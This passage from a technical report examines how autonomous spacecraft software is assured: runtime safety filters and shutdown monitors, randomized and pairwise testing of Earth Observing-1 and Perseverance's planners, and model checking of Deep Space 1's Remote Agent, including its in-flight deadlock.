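rate of change of *h* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here α is a function that rises with *h* and equals zero when *h* is zero; in the example it is 0.1 × *h*. The closer the satellite gets to a limit, the more slowly it must approach, and it may not pass the limit. Real reaction wheels change a satellite's turning speed, not its angle directly, so a working filter needs a more complicated condition that allows for the time the satellite takes to slow down.

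The Air Force team's limits covered collisions, approach speed, sensor exposure to the Sun, antenna pointing, temperature, battery charge and fuel. The filter handled most of them at once, and a switching design handled those that did not fit the filter's mathematics, such as total fuel use. Neither design depends on how the main controller works, so engineers could also use either one to check commands from a script or a person.

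Putting such a check on a planner would be harder. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a check can do depends on which commands it can access. A check that receives only waypoints, the positions or directions the satellite should reach next, tends to intervene unnecessarily and can't directly enforce limits on torque or speed. MEXEC works at a higher level, where a command may start a whole sequence. A check at that level would probably have to block the task or fall back on another schedule, much as SCL and ASTERIA's stop rule did.

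### What the guarantee assumes

The filter guarantees that a satellite that starts within its limits will stay within them, but only if the filter's model of the satellite's motion is accurate enough, the sensors report the true state, and the filter finishes its calculation in time. There must also be a command that satisfies all the limits and that the hardware is strong enough to carry out.

The limits have to cover everything dangerous, and the same assumption of completeness was a problem for ASTERIA's hazard list. In the Air Force program's prototype interface, operators can change the limits, reprioritize them or turn some off. That helps when a mission changes, but the filter doesn't enforce a limit that an operator has turned off.

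Limits can also conflict. For example, turning an antenna toward Earth might point a sensor at the Sun. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) handles this by letting the filter break one chosen limit, with a penalty so large that the filter breaks it only when no other solution exists. The chosen limit is the one on communication, because a satellite needs to point its antenna at the ground only during contacts.

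If the filter still finds no solution, their simulation passes the original command through unchanged. This is convenient in a simulation, but on a spacecraft it would remove the check when the limits were hardest to satisfy. ASTERIA's rule, by contrast, was to stop if in doubt. A flight team would have to choose a response to this situation and include it in the assurance case.

The controller and the filter may not fail independently either. Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues report that networks trained with a filter in place can come to depend on it. The filter intervenes whenever the network gets into a risky state, so the network never learns to avoid such states, and the safeguard makes the controller worse. The remedy is to penalize the network during training each time the filter intervenes.

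### Evidence from simulation

McQuinn and colleagues tested their filter in 5,000 simulated runs, each lasting 2,000 seconds and starting from a safe state. The satellite stayed within every enforced limit in 98.32% of the runs. In the other 84, it broke at least one, most often the limit on pointing a sensor at the Sun, which accounted for 43 of the failures. The conditions were favorable, since the filter had exact measurements, no outside disturbances acted on the satellite, and no main controller was sending bad commands. The count also left out the communication limit because the filter was allowed to break it.

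A failure rate of 1.68% shows that the assumptions can fail even in a clean simulation, though it does not disprove the mathematics. Failures were more common when two of the reaction wheels started near their speed limits, plausibly because a wheel near its limit has little capacity left to turn the satellite.

In a separate run, the team gave the satellite an aggressive controller. Without the filter, the satellite turned too fast and its battery fell below the minimum after about 400 seconds. With the filter, it slightly broke the communication limit but stayed within all the others. This run tests the filter's purpose more directly, but it is a single example.

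Speed seems to be less of a problem. On processors suitable for spacecraft, most versions of the Air Force program's filter took well under 2 milliseconds to run, and a controller that acts ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each cycle. The filter runs faster when the controller's commands are already safe, so engineers should time it with unsafe commands.

The program also flew drones in a cage to imitate satellites, which added real disturbances and measurement noise. The drones stayed on task and within their limits. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports that the laboratory put a second safety filter on each drone. This was prudent, but it means the drones never depended entirely on the filter under test.

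*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a harder task, with linked filters for a spacecraft that approaches a tumbling object and grasps it with a robotic arm. The evidence also comes from simulation.

### Evidence from flight

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues tested a learned controller on a six-unit CubeSat. It had to keep a sensor within 30° of a chosen direction and at least 45° from the Sun. As the Sun came near, the controller turned the sensor away to keep the required separation, so it missed its pointing target from about 1,250 seconds into the test.

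The team also applied a "watchdog" to the flight data. This statistical model predicts the controller's performance from activity inside its neural network. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing target. That would be a useful warning, but it comes from one event, in which the controller was making the right trade-off. The team had fitted the watchdog to simulations, so an error in those simulations could distort both the controller's test results and the watchdog's forecasts. They leave the performance of the runtime assurance itself to a later paper.

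*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the Safety Cage, a separate module that ran alongside a neural network controlling a satellite in orbit. On 30 October 2025 the network became the first learned controller to steer a satellite, a three-unit CubeSat called InnoCube. If the satellite turned faster than 20° per second on any axis, or another monitored value passed its limit, the Safety Cage would disable the network and stop sending commands to the reaction wheels. Other limits capped the wheels' speed and acceleration, and experiments could last no more than 15 minutes.

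Doing nothing is a safe response on InnoCube because it has solar panels on all its long sides and gains energy even while tumbling. A satellite with panels on one side could run out of power. A wheel that shuts down while spinning fast can pass its momentum to the satellite and set it turning, so capping the wheels' speed limits that danger. The cap also gives some protection if the gyroscope fails. The network and the 20° limit both rely on measured turning rates, so a gyroscope that read too low could cause errors in both, but the module checks wheel speeds separately.

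The Safety Cage never had to intervene. In the reported tests, the network pointed the satellite to within about 1° of its target, even though the wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds. These results are good evidence that the controller works and suggest that the limits did not cause needless shutdowns, but they provide no evidence that the shutdown would work in orbit.

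The team could get that evidence with little effort. Operators can change the Safety Cage's limits by radio, so they could lower the turning limit from 20° to 1° per second and command an ordinary turn. In one series of tests the satellite turned through 120° in as little as 44 seconds, an average of about 2.7° per second, which would exceed the lowered limit. If the Safety Cage works, it will disable the network and leave the satellite drifting slowly, a state its designers already consider safe.

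## Testing software that can produce too many schedules to try

InnoCube's operators could test their shutdown limit with one well-chosen turn because the limit does only one thing. But a planner may produce a different schedule whenever the battery, the temperature or an earlier task differs from the forecast, so nobody can try every schedule in advance.

Operators can run a command sequence through a testbed before sending it to the spacecraft, but a planner creates its schedule only after it receives its instructions. Testers therefore have to choose some of the situations the planner might meet, test it in those, and argue that it will do as well in the rest. A critic can challenge that argument by questioning the choice of situations or the realism of the testbed.

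### 69 billion cases

Cichy and colleagues worked out what it would take to test Earth Observing-1's autonomy software exhaustively. They listed 36 parameters that could affect a run. Most described the satellite, such as whether an instrument cover was open, and the others described the mission, such as when a ground contact began. Even if each parameter had just one normal value and one failure value, the number of cases would be:

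2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

Each case covered seven days of operations and took a few hours to run. At three hours per case, one computer would need more than 23 million years to run them all. The count also excludes anything that might change during a run, and each additional parameter would double it.

The team was short of time and money, so it decided early to concentrate on safety. It could tolerate a missed observation but not a damaged satellite. The tests had to support three claims:

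- The plans from CASPER, the planner, are consistent with its own model and with the model used by SCL, the executive.
- SCL sends no command that breaks the spacecraft's constraints.
- Both models correctly contain the spacecraft's operating and safety limits.

CASPER could obey a wrong model perfectly, so the claim about the limits needed evidence from outside the models.

### How the team chose its tests

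The tests began with a baseline scenario that included every kind of action the software would command. The satellite turned to a target, took an image and turned back. It usually repeated this sequence until it had taken five images, which filled the recorder. It then sent the images to the ground and reformatted the recorder. The engineers knew what a correct run looked like, so they could easily trace an odd result to its cause.

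They then varied the parameters at random around this baseline. For example, a ground contact normally lasted about ten minutes, and the team accepted anything from 7 to 13. Under the team's rule, the contact's length came from a bell curve centered on ten minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, which put about 95% of the values in that range. Other test sets used curves that made unusual values and failures more common.

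In another set of tests, the simulator also changed conditions during the run. It could vary the result of an activity or change any parameter at any moment, whether or not the software had just sent a command. For instance, an instrument could switch off halfway through an observation.

An automated program set up and evaluated the runs. In the first six months it simulated more than six years of operations, or a little over 300 seven-day cases. That many random tests cover ordinary variation well but can easily miss rare combinations. If three particular parameters each have an independent 5% chance of an extreme value, all three are extreme in only one in 8,000 cases (0.05³).

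Before clearing a new version for flight, the team required a minimum amount of simulated operation without an identified failure. The required time was much shorter on the more realistic testbeds, which could not run faster than real time. The last column of the table is a calculation of how much evidence a failure-free run provides. If failures occur at random, *m* days apart on average, the chance of seeing none in *T* days is e^(−*T*/*m*), which is about 5% when *T* is three times *m*.

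| Testbed | Realism | Clean run required | Average gap between failures that would still pass one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | Tests the models but not the timing | 1 year | 4 months |
| Single-board computers | Run the flight operating system | 1 month | 10 days |
| Flight testbeds | Run the flight software on a flight-type processor | 1 week | 2.3 days |

Most of the evidence therefore came from the least realistic machines. A year of testing without failures on a workstation is fairly good evidence that CASPER and SCL follow their models in many situations. Testing on a flight testbed gives better evidence about timing, but a version that failed every two or three days on average could have got through a week there by luck.

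### The separate safety monitor

On the workstations and single-board computers, a simulator checked each run against the constraints in CASPER's own model, so it could detect violations of those constraints but not errors in the constraints themselves. If someone had entered the Hyperion instrument's limit in the model as 29 minutes instead of 19, CASPER could have left the instrument on for 25 minutes, and the simulator would have passed the run because it used the same wrong number.

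The team therefore developed a separate safety monitor without knowledge of either model. It read the actual spacecraft commands that the autonomy software produced and fed them to state machines, small programs that track which state something is in. For Hyperion, a state machine would need two states, on and off, and a clock. It would switch to "on" when it read the command to turn Hyperion on, and report a violation if 19 minutes passed without the command to turn it off. In the example, it would catch the error that the simulator missed. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect.

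The monitor's results are stronger evidence than the planner's own checks because a single error in a model could not make both wrong. Because the monitor read the final commands, it could also catch errors that SCL introduced when expanding a correct plan.

However, the monitor was not fully independent, because its constraints came from the same safety and model reviews as the planner's. If the reviewers had written down 29 minutes, or had forgotten the limit, the monitor would also have passed the run. The monitor therefore supports the claim that the models correctly contain the limits the reviewers listed, but the claim that the list was complete still depends on the reviews.

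The monitor looked only for violations. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes additional software that checked whether CASPER had achieved the goals in each test.

### Faults that the testbeds hid

The monitor could check only what happened on a testbed, and some of Earth Observing-1's faults appeared only in orbit. The flight testbeds had no instruments, so software simulated them. When the team first sent harmless test commands through the new software in September 2003, the satellite's Advanced Land Imager rejected one because part of it was set incorrectly. The simulated instrument had accepted the command because nobody had programmed it to check that part.

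In orbit, the instruments received the command to start collecting data several seconds after the software sent it. This delay had not shown up on the ground, and it mattered because many observations lasted only eight seconds. The team measured the delay in flight and changed SCL's model to send the command earlier.

In November 2003, the processor running the autonomy software reset itself during an observation. A memory-checking task had to run at least once every eight seconds, but image collection and a new higher-priority task had together delayed it too long. The engineers could not reproduce the reset on the testbed and found the cause by inspecting the code.

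The same processor reset again the following April after a routine command from the ground. The autonomy software sent many more commands than the original designers had allowed for, and a buffer overflowed. Ground tests had missed the overflow because they left out the operators' normal stream of commands. The software was out of use for several days.

Testing more combinations of the 36 parameters would probably not have exposed any of these faults, because no parameter described processor load, the operators' other commands or the contents of an individual command. To find the faults on the ground, the team would have needed a more realistic testbed or a more realistic way of using it. JPL concludes from the April reset that the testbed should have been used more realistically.

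An unrealistic testbed can also waste engineers' time on faults that the spacecraft doesn't have. During ground tests of one type of downlink, the testbed's main computer kept resetting, which the spacecraft's computer had never done in orbit. Engineers eventually caused the same reset with ordinary ground commands, without involving the autonomy software, and concluded that the testbed was at fault. The downlink then worked in flight.

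### Pairwise testing

In pairwise testing, testers choose a few values for each parameter and build a set of tests in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Random tests leave it to chance whether two awkward values occur in the same run. Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that most faults need only one or two particular conditions to appear.

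The imaginary satellite's radio must stay at or below 60 °C. Its panel can be at 20 or 35 °C, the radio can start at the panel's temperature or 15 degrees above it, and a transmission can last five or ten minutes. These conditions give eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of values from any two conditions. At the heating and cooling rates used earlier, a five-minute transmission adds 9.6 degrees, while an initial 15-degree excess over the panel's temperature falls to 11.6 degrees.

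| Test | Panel | Radio at start | Transmission | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C | Same as panel | 5 minutes | 29.6 °C |
| 2 | 20 °C | 15 degrees warmer | 10 minutes | 46 °C |
| 3 | 35 °C | Same as panel | 10 minutes | 52 °C |
| 4 | 35 °C | 15 degrees warmer | 5 minutes | 56.2 °C |

Test 4 combines a hot panel with a warm radio, test 3 combines a hot panel with a long transmission, and test 2 combines a warm radio with a long transmission. All four tests pass, but none combines all three conditions, and that combination reaches 61 °C. Another set of four tests also covers every pair and happens to include the dangerous case, so two testers could apply the method correctly and only one would find the fault.

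The savings are much larger with more parameters. In a later version of its test plan, the Earth Observing-1 team had 38 parameters with five values each. Varying one parameter at a time would take 4 × 38 + 1 = 153 tests, and the cause of any failure would be easy to identify, but two unusual values would never occur together. The number of pairs of values is:

(38 × 37 ÷ 2) × 5 × 5 = 17,575

Testing each of the 17,575 pairs in a separate run would have been impractical, because the team expected to have time for only about 2,400 runs. But each run sets all 38 parameters and so covers 703 pairs, which means that at least 17,575 ÷ 703 = 25 runs are necessary. The team planned to cover every pair in fewer than 100 runs, using a method that Remote Agent's testers had used on Deep Space 1.

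Besides three-way faults like the one in the radio, pairwise tests can miss a fault that appears only at a value between those the testers chose, or one that depends on a parameter nobody listed. They can also miss a fault that depends on the order of events, because a table of starting conditions does not specify whether a stop command arrives just before or just after the planner hands over a task.

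On ASTERIA, Smith and colleagues used a related method, high-throughput testing, which can handle some problems that depend on the order of events. It works from statecharts, diagrams of the states a component can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Testers add constraints so that the test generator uses only valid paths through the diagram. The generator then searches for a small set of paths that covers the required combinations. For MEXEC, one path might deliver the stop command while the planner is calculating and the executive is waiting, and another might deliver it while a task is running.

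In ASTERIA's assurance case, such tests support the claim that the interactions are safe from every hazard the team has identified. Smith and colleagues report that the method produced efficient sets of tests, but its coverage depends on how accurate the statecharts are. If a statechart had shown a sequence as finished as soon as the flight software replied "complete", the generator could have covered every path without producing the overlap between sequences that the developers saw on the testbed.

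### Perseverance's test campaign

Perseverance's testers concentrated on individual capabilities, such as managing the battery or waking the rover. They did most of their work for the planner's first release in spring 2022. Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign satisfied 154 requirements through 32 verification activities, each a set of related tests. Reich and Chien count 182 test cases in 35 activities as of early 2025.

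The team kept a table that matched each requirement with the activities that provided evidence for it. Reviewers discussed the proposed tests before an engineer ran them, and the test leads had to approve the results. This process provides good evidence that the planner meets its written requirements in the conditions tested, but weaker evidence that the requirements were the right ones.

At least one requirement was scheduled for the wrong release. To save computing time, the planner can consider a limited number of activities at once and bring in others as space becomes available. The developers had postponed this feature to the second release, but tests of the whole system showed that plans covering several sols would need more activities than expected, so the team moved it to an earlier release. In one test of the feature, the team used a plan with 20 activities and lowered the limit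 to ten to check that the planner would bring in the rest in stages, which it did.

The team resolved all the campaign's 57 anomalies by correcting the software or, in some cases, adopting a workaround such as a new flight rule. After a correction, the test engineer repeated the scenario in which the problem had appeared. The team also repeated a large share of the earlier tests when a new version of the flight software arrived.

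The 57 anomalies show that the tests could find real faults, but not how many remain. Gaines reports that five anomalies in the planner's first year of regular use on Mars involved flaws in its software. In one, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, through a UHF radio link, and the rover rejected the plan file.

### From a fast simulation to the rover's twin

The team could run the planner at four levels of realism:

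| Test level | Real parts | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Trying out and refining tests |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computers | Computing speed, and heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, imaging and other complete activities |

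The Workstation Testset ran at least six times faster than real time, and several people could use it at once. Unlike Earth Observing-1's workstations, it ran the rover's other flight software as well as the planner, so tests could reveal a mismatch between the planner and the sequencer. The battery, temperatures and machinery were still simulated, so a wrong assumption about how fast a motor warms would affect every test.

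The testers also converted the rover's own plans from sols 100 to 600 into the new format and ran them with the planner in control. For a stretch of fast driving between sols 385 and 410, they compared how far the rover could drive under each scheme.

These replays support the claim that the planner can handle the kinds of days operators actually plan. Reich and Chien say the flight plans and data took the place of formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a computer runs large numbers of randomly varied cases. They add that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing, when no plans from Mars yet existed.

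Dropping the random tests was reasonable, but it narrowed the range of situations tested. Past plans contain only the combinations that operators chose and the conditions that the rover met. A Martian year lasts about 669 sols, so 500 sols of plans cover only three-quarters of one cycle of seasons. The rover's battery and motors will also be older on later sols than in any of the replays. The tests of individual capabilities had to cover the conditions missing from the record.

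### A failed activity and a cold motor

One of those tests concerned dependencies in a plan with five activities, A to E. C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run if C had finished or had not been scheduled, and E depended on D in the same way. The test engineer sent a command that made A fail. The planner correctly removed C from the schedule and kept D and E. Parjan and Gaines explain that the rover's driving team intended to arrange activities this way so that losing one would not cancel the rest of the day's activities.

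Another test covered a case that a replayed plan would be unlikely to contain. B could run if A had succeeded or if an activity called X had not been scheduled, but the plan contained no X. Under the requirements, any condition about a nonexistent activity counts as false, even a condition that it has *not* been scheduled. The engineer made A fail after the planner had committed B, so neither condition for running B was met.

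Simulation is good enough for most of this testing, because whether activity C may run after activity A fails is a matter of logic, and the Workstation Testset uses the same flight software as the rover. The tests support the claim that the planner applies dependencies as written. Operators can still write the wrong dependency, such as one that lets the rover photograph the result of a drive that never took place.

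Heating depends far more on the physical world. Gaines calls it by far the most complicated part of the planner. Depending on the time of day, a device may be warm enough to need no heating or too cold for the heaters to warm it sufficiently. The planner may also have to make a new schedule when only some heaters are already on.

To test it, engineers replaced the temperature readings with their own values, which could imitate the daily rise and fall in temperature or the gradual warming of a motor. They also altered the tables that the planner uses to decide how long to heat a device, and marked devices as unhealthy. For example, the planner might schedule ten minutes to heat a motor from a predicted −50 °C to the required −40 °C, at one degree a minute. If a tester sets the reading to −60 °C, the software should extend the heating to 20 minutes before turning the motor.

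A pass shows only that the planner responds correctly to the readings it receives, not that a real motor warms by one degree a minute or that the whole motor is warm when its sensor reaches −40 °C. The Mission System Testbed provided more realistic connections to the heating electronics, but its temperatures were still simulated. The twin rover has real heaters and motors, but it warms them in Earth's air, which carries heat away much faster than the thin air of Mars. Temperature measurements from Perseverance's first 500 sols let the testers compare their simulated motors with real ones on Mars.

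## What mathematical analysis and model checking add

Perseverance's testers could set a simulated temperature to any value, but they had much less control over the order in which programs running at the same time took their steps. Some errors appear only in one rare order. Engineers can search for such errors with model checking. They write a simplified model of the software and a property that should always hold. A program called a model checker then explores every state the model can reach, and if the property fails, it lists the steps that led to the failure.

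Engineers used model checking on Deep Space 1's Remote Agent. They relied on mathematical analysis by hand for Perseverance's planner, mainly to show that it would always finish and how long it could take.

### An event between two steps

Suppose an executive and a planner run as separate processes and exchange messages. The executive checks whether a new message has arrived. If there is none, it goes to sleep until the next one comes. The planner sends a message and then sleeps until the executive answers. The executive always checks before it sleeps, so the planner's message can arrive at three points:

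| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Send, check | The executive finds the message and answers |
| Check, sleep, send | The message wakes the executive, which answers |
| Check, send, sleep | The executive sleeps through a message that has already come, and the planner waits for an answer |

The last order produces a deadlock, in which each process waits for something only the other can provide. If the gap between checking and sleeping is ten microseconds, and the message comes at a random moment in each second, the deadlock occurs about once in 100,000 exchanges. Testers could easily miss it, but a model checker finds it at once because it tries all three orders.

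The usual fix is a critical section, a group of steps that no other process may interrupt. If checking and going to sleep form a critical section, the message must arrive before both or after both, and the executive responds either way.

Real software has far more possible orderings to check. Two processes with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A model checker saves work by recognizing states it has already visited, and these two processes have only 121 (11 × 11) combinations of positions. But each new process or variable multiplies the total. A shared counter with 1,000 possible values could raise it to 121,000, so engineers usually have to leave details out of the model.

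### Checking Remote Agent before flight

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the SPIN model checker on part of Remote Agent's executive, two years before Remote Agent flew. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes the work. The group studied how tasks reserve the conditions they need. For example, a task that needed the camera on would lock that condition in a table, so no other task could turn the camera off. A background process compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state. If the camera went off unexpectedly, this process was supposed to interrupt every task that relied on it. Otherwise, the process slept until something changed.

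The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a small number of tasks and conditions. They then checked two properties. One was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The other was that whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks relying on it eventually stop. In the notation SPIN uses, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", the second property is roughly:

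□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The group used SPIN to find five errors. Four depended on the order in which processes ran, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In one of the four, the background process could interrupt a task just before it released a lock, so the task ended without releasing it. The programmers had protected all the other code against such an interruption, but not the release.

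Another of the four errors was the one in the example above. The background process checked for new events, found none and decided to sleep. If a condition broke after the check but before the process slept, the process slept anyway and the failure went unnoticed. The group recommended putting the check and the sleep in a single critical section.

Each check took SPIN 20 seconds or less, but building the model took about 12 person-weeks. Remote Agent's programmers thought other methods would probably have missed the errors.

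### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at about 11 a.m. California time on 17 May 1999. Around seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the ion engine. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft and the rest of the software were healthy. The executive could still accept low-level commands, so the team used these to collect information and then ended the run. Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives.

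By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that ran plans. An event had arrived after one process checked for it but before that process began to wait. The process that sent the event was waiting for a signal from the first, so neither could continue. The model checker SPIN had found the same kind of error two years earlier in a different part of the executive.

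The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, including more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. It occurred after about 20 hours in flight. If conditions had been the same throughout, a single failure in those 320 hours would have had a 1 in 16 chance of falling in the last 20. That could be bad luck, but Havelund and colleagues point out that the order of steps is very sensitive to the operating system and other running software. Testbed hours may therefore be poor evidence about this kind of error in flight.

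The team wrote a patch and a new six-hour scenario covering the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight. Nayak and colleagues report that the project accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. The software therefore flew again with a known error. This was sensible for a six-hour run, since the deadlock was unlikely to recur and the team had prepared a procedure in case it did.

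During the second run, on Friday 21 May, a message about the ion engine's state got lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. Without that confirmation, Remote Agent broke off the engine's startup, and its record of the engine's state was wrong from then on. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, write that nobody had determined why the message disappeared. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but the team had excluded protection against lost messages from the experiment's scope. The wrong record did no harm, and the team considered all its objectives met.

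### A weekend with the source code

The Ames group wanted to know whether its tools could have found the deadlock. On the Friday of the second run, it received the executive's source code, knowing only that the problem involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. The members gave themselves until Monday, when the flight team would return and might reveal the answer.

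Some of the group read through the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they handed these to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java. The group's tool, Java PathFinder, translated it for the model checker SPIN, which found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

This is good evidence that a model checker can quickly settle a specific suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would have found the error without help. People chose the 700 lines, and members of both teams recognized the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search.

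The group also made the model's event counter run 0, 1, 2 and back to 0, because the real software counted without limit and would have given the checker endless new states. Three events would then look like none, and the group had not proved that errors in the real software would still appear in the model. A later tool replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the count this process remembers equals the current count". When a new event arrives, a true statement becomes false. If the statement was already false and nothing else settles its new value, the checker tries both true and false. This method can raise false alarms, but it keeps every behavior of the program it starts from.

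### What the 1997 result could support

After the programmers had fixed the errors and the group had repeated the check, an assurance case could have used the result to support the narrow claim that no order of steps breaks either property in this model of the lock-table code with these few tasks. Shortening that to "SPIN verified the executive" would have been easy, but it would have made the claim false. The group had set out to evaluate the tool, not to approve Remote Agent, and it lacked the resources to model everything. After the group had finished, the programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight.

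Even for the code it covered, the result depended on how accurately the model represented that code. Every error in the model was also in the real code, but the group had made most of its simplifications informally and might have removed other errors along with the details. The lost message shows a similar limit, since even an exhaustive check of a model in which every message arrives will not show what happens when one doesn't.

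The 1997 work could have helped engineers check the unexamined code with less effort. Programmers who had once checked for an event and then waited, without a critical section, might well do so again. In an assurance case, "other code may contain the same pattern" would be a defeater, and engineers could address it by searching the source code, without building a model. They would have to repeat the search whenever someone added code.

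### Placing activities without backtracking

Deep Space 1's planner used backtracking. When it could not fit in an activity, it undid earlier choices and tried others. Backtracking can find plans that a simpler method would miss, but how long it will take is hard to predict. Nayak and colleagues describe 22 planner problems that came to light in early 1999, after formal testing. In most of them, the planner was working correctly but ran out of time while trying alternatives. The project had compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the gaps that had made planning easy.

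In flight, the planner backtracked far more on its first plan than it had in a ground test the day before, because two files of asteroid targets differed. The team had some anxious moments, but the planner still found a plan.

Perseverance's planner never backtracks within a planning run, so once it has placed an activity, it does not move or delete it during that run. Rabideau and Benowitz (2017), in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*, describe an early version of the method. The planner takes activities in the order of priority that operators set, and for each one it finds the start times that every timeline allows. Suppose the battery allows an activity to start at any time after 11:00, and a communication window rules out starts between 11:30 and 12:15. The activity can start between 11:00 and 11:30 or after 12:15, so the prototype would choose 11:00. If no time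 works, the planner leaves the activity out. The next run can plan everything not yet committed afresh.

With 20 activities and ten possible start times for each, a backtracking search might try 10²⁰ combinations in the worst case before giving up. Scheduling the activities one at a time, without revisiting earlier choices, requires checking at most 20 × 10 = 200 placements.

Because the planner does not backtrack, it can miss a better schedule. Suppose activity A can run at any time, activity B must start at noon, and the two cannot overlap. If A has the higher priority and noon is the earliest time available, the planner schedules A at noon and drops B. A backtracking planner could have moved A to the afternoon and kept both.

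JPL's engineers deliberately kept the planner's requirements loose. It had to consider activities in priority order and schedule each one only if doing so broke no constraint. It did not have to find the best schedule, or even include every mandatory activity. The assurance case can therefore rest on the claim that the schedule respects the constraints in the plan, which is much easier to support than a claim that no better schedule exists.

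The method for managing energy involves a similar trade-off. Chi, Chien and Agrawal compare three ways to find valid start times when an activity also affects how long the rover must stay awake. The team chose Probe, which is sound but incomplete, meaning that every start time it returns is valid but it may miss others. The rover can lose an observation if Probe misses a valid time, but an invalid time could drain the battery.

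The simple planner shifts some of the difficulty to operators on the ground. If activity B depends on activity A, operators must give A the higher priority, or the planner will consider B too early and never schedule it. The developers debated having the planner handle such dependencies itself, but decided that this could conflict with what operators intended. Gaines and colleagues say that setting priorities can be quite challenging because a plan can unfold in so many ways. An assurance case that relies on the simple planner therefore also needs evidence that operators can set its priorities well.

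### Showing that the planner finishes

The planner considers each activity once, so engineers could work out a limit on its running time. Rabideau and Benowitz found that for *N* activities and *T* timelines, the worst-case running time grows in proportion to *T* × *N*³. This growth comes mainly from the battery timeline. To place each activity, the planner tries it at every point where the projected charge changes and recalculates the later points each time. With about *N* points to try and *N* to recalculate, that takes about *N*² steps for one activity and *N*³ for all of them.

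A more detailed formula, which Chien presents in his 2025 talk, also counts preheats, the periods of heating before an activity. For *n* activities and *p* preheats, its largest term simplifies to:

[8 + 128(1 + *p*)³] × *n*³

Doubling the number of activities multiplies this term by eight. Adding the first preheat raises the part in square brackets from 136 to 1,032, so heating makes planning much slower as well as harder to test.

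The formula helped persuade the team to remove a search routine. The time a motor needs to warm up depends on when heating begins, but the planner starts from the time when the activity should begin. It therefore has to find a heating start that makes the motor ready at the right moment. A root-finding routine does this by making a guess, checking the error and guessing again, and engineers would have to prove that the guesses always settle on an answer. The team replaced the routine with an inverted table. This invented example shows the idea:

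| Heating starts | Heating takes | Motor is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 60 minutes | 10:00 |
| 9:30 | 40 minutes | 10:10 |
| 10:00 | 20 minutes | 10:20 |

For an activity at 10:10, the planner looks in the last column and reads back to 9:30. The lookup takes a fixed time. With the open-ended search gone, the team could argue that the whole planner terminates, because the size of the input limits the work in every part.

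Chien classes this analysis as an informal method because people did the reasoning and no program checked it. The analysis covers only the algorithm, so a programming error in the planner's roughly 56,000 lines of code could still cause an endless loop. The team needed tests and code reviews to check that the code implemented the algorithm correctly.

### From steps to seconds

The formula counts steps, so the team had to measure how long they took. Bhaskaran, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Using a Model of Scheduler Runtime to Improve the Effectiveness of Scheduling*, ran the planner on artificial plans of 60 activities. Planning time grew in proportion to the number of activities when the battery had plenty of charge, but with the square of that number when charge was low, because the rover had to sleep and recharge between activities and the planner had to project each cycle. Only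 a plan that combined low charge, preheats and an awkward order of activities came close to the theoretical worst case. Tests with a full battery would therefore underestimate how long planning can take.

JPL allowed 60 seconds for each run of the planner. The limit matters because the planner cannot change activities that are due to start before the run ends. At the expected 15 runs per sol, planning could take up to 15 minutes, or about 8% of the rover's productive time.

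Bhaskaran and colleagues tried to recover some of that time by predicting how long each run would take. They adjusted the predictions so that only 5% were too short. At 15 runs per sol, if the errors were independent, at least one prediction would still be too short on 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% of sols. Their simulation had no way to handle late runs, so it treated them as if they had finished on time. A flight version would have needed a tested way to handle them. The team decided that the gains did not justify the extra complexity and kept a fixed allowance.

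A limit on each run does not stop the planner from running too often. Reich and Chien describe a separate throttle that spaces out the runs so that other software gets its share of processor time.

### Four obstacles to formal methods

Formal methods include model checking, machine-checked proofs and static analyzers like those used on MEXEC. In his 2022 survey, Chien finds that static analyzers were the only formal methods used on most of the planners and other autonomy software flown by then. Exceptions include Remote Agent and the Curiosity rover's flight software, on which engineers used the model checker SPIN to look for timing errors in critical code.

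Chien still thinks formal methods are essential, because testing leaves errors behind. He cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code for the Space Shuttle's software, which was checked very thoroughly. Code the size of Perseverance's planner would have five or six defects at that rate, and about 11 at the rate he gives for leading software companies. He names four obstacles to using formal methods more widely.

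Specification takes a great deal of work. To prove that a planner produces only valid plans, engineers need exact descriptions of its model, how it builds plans and what "valid" means. They also need to check these descriptions, because any of them can be wrong.

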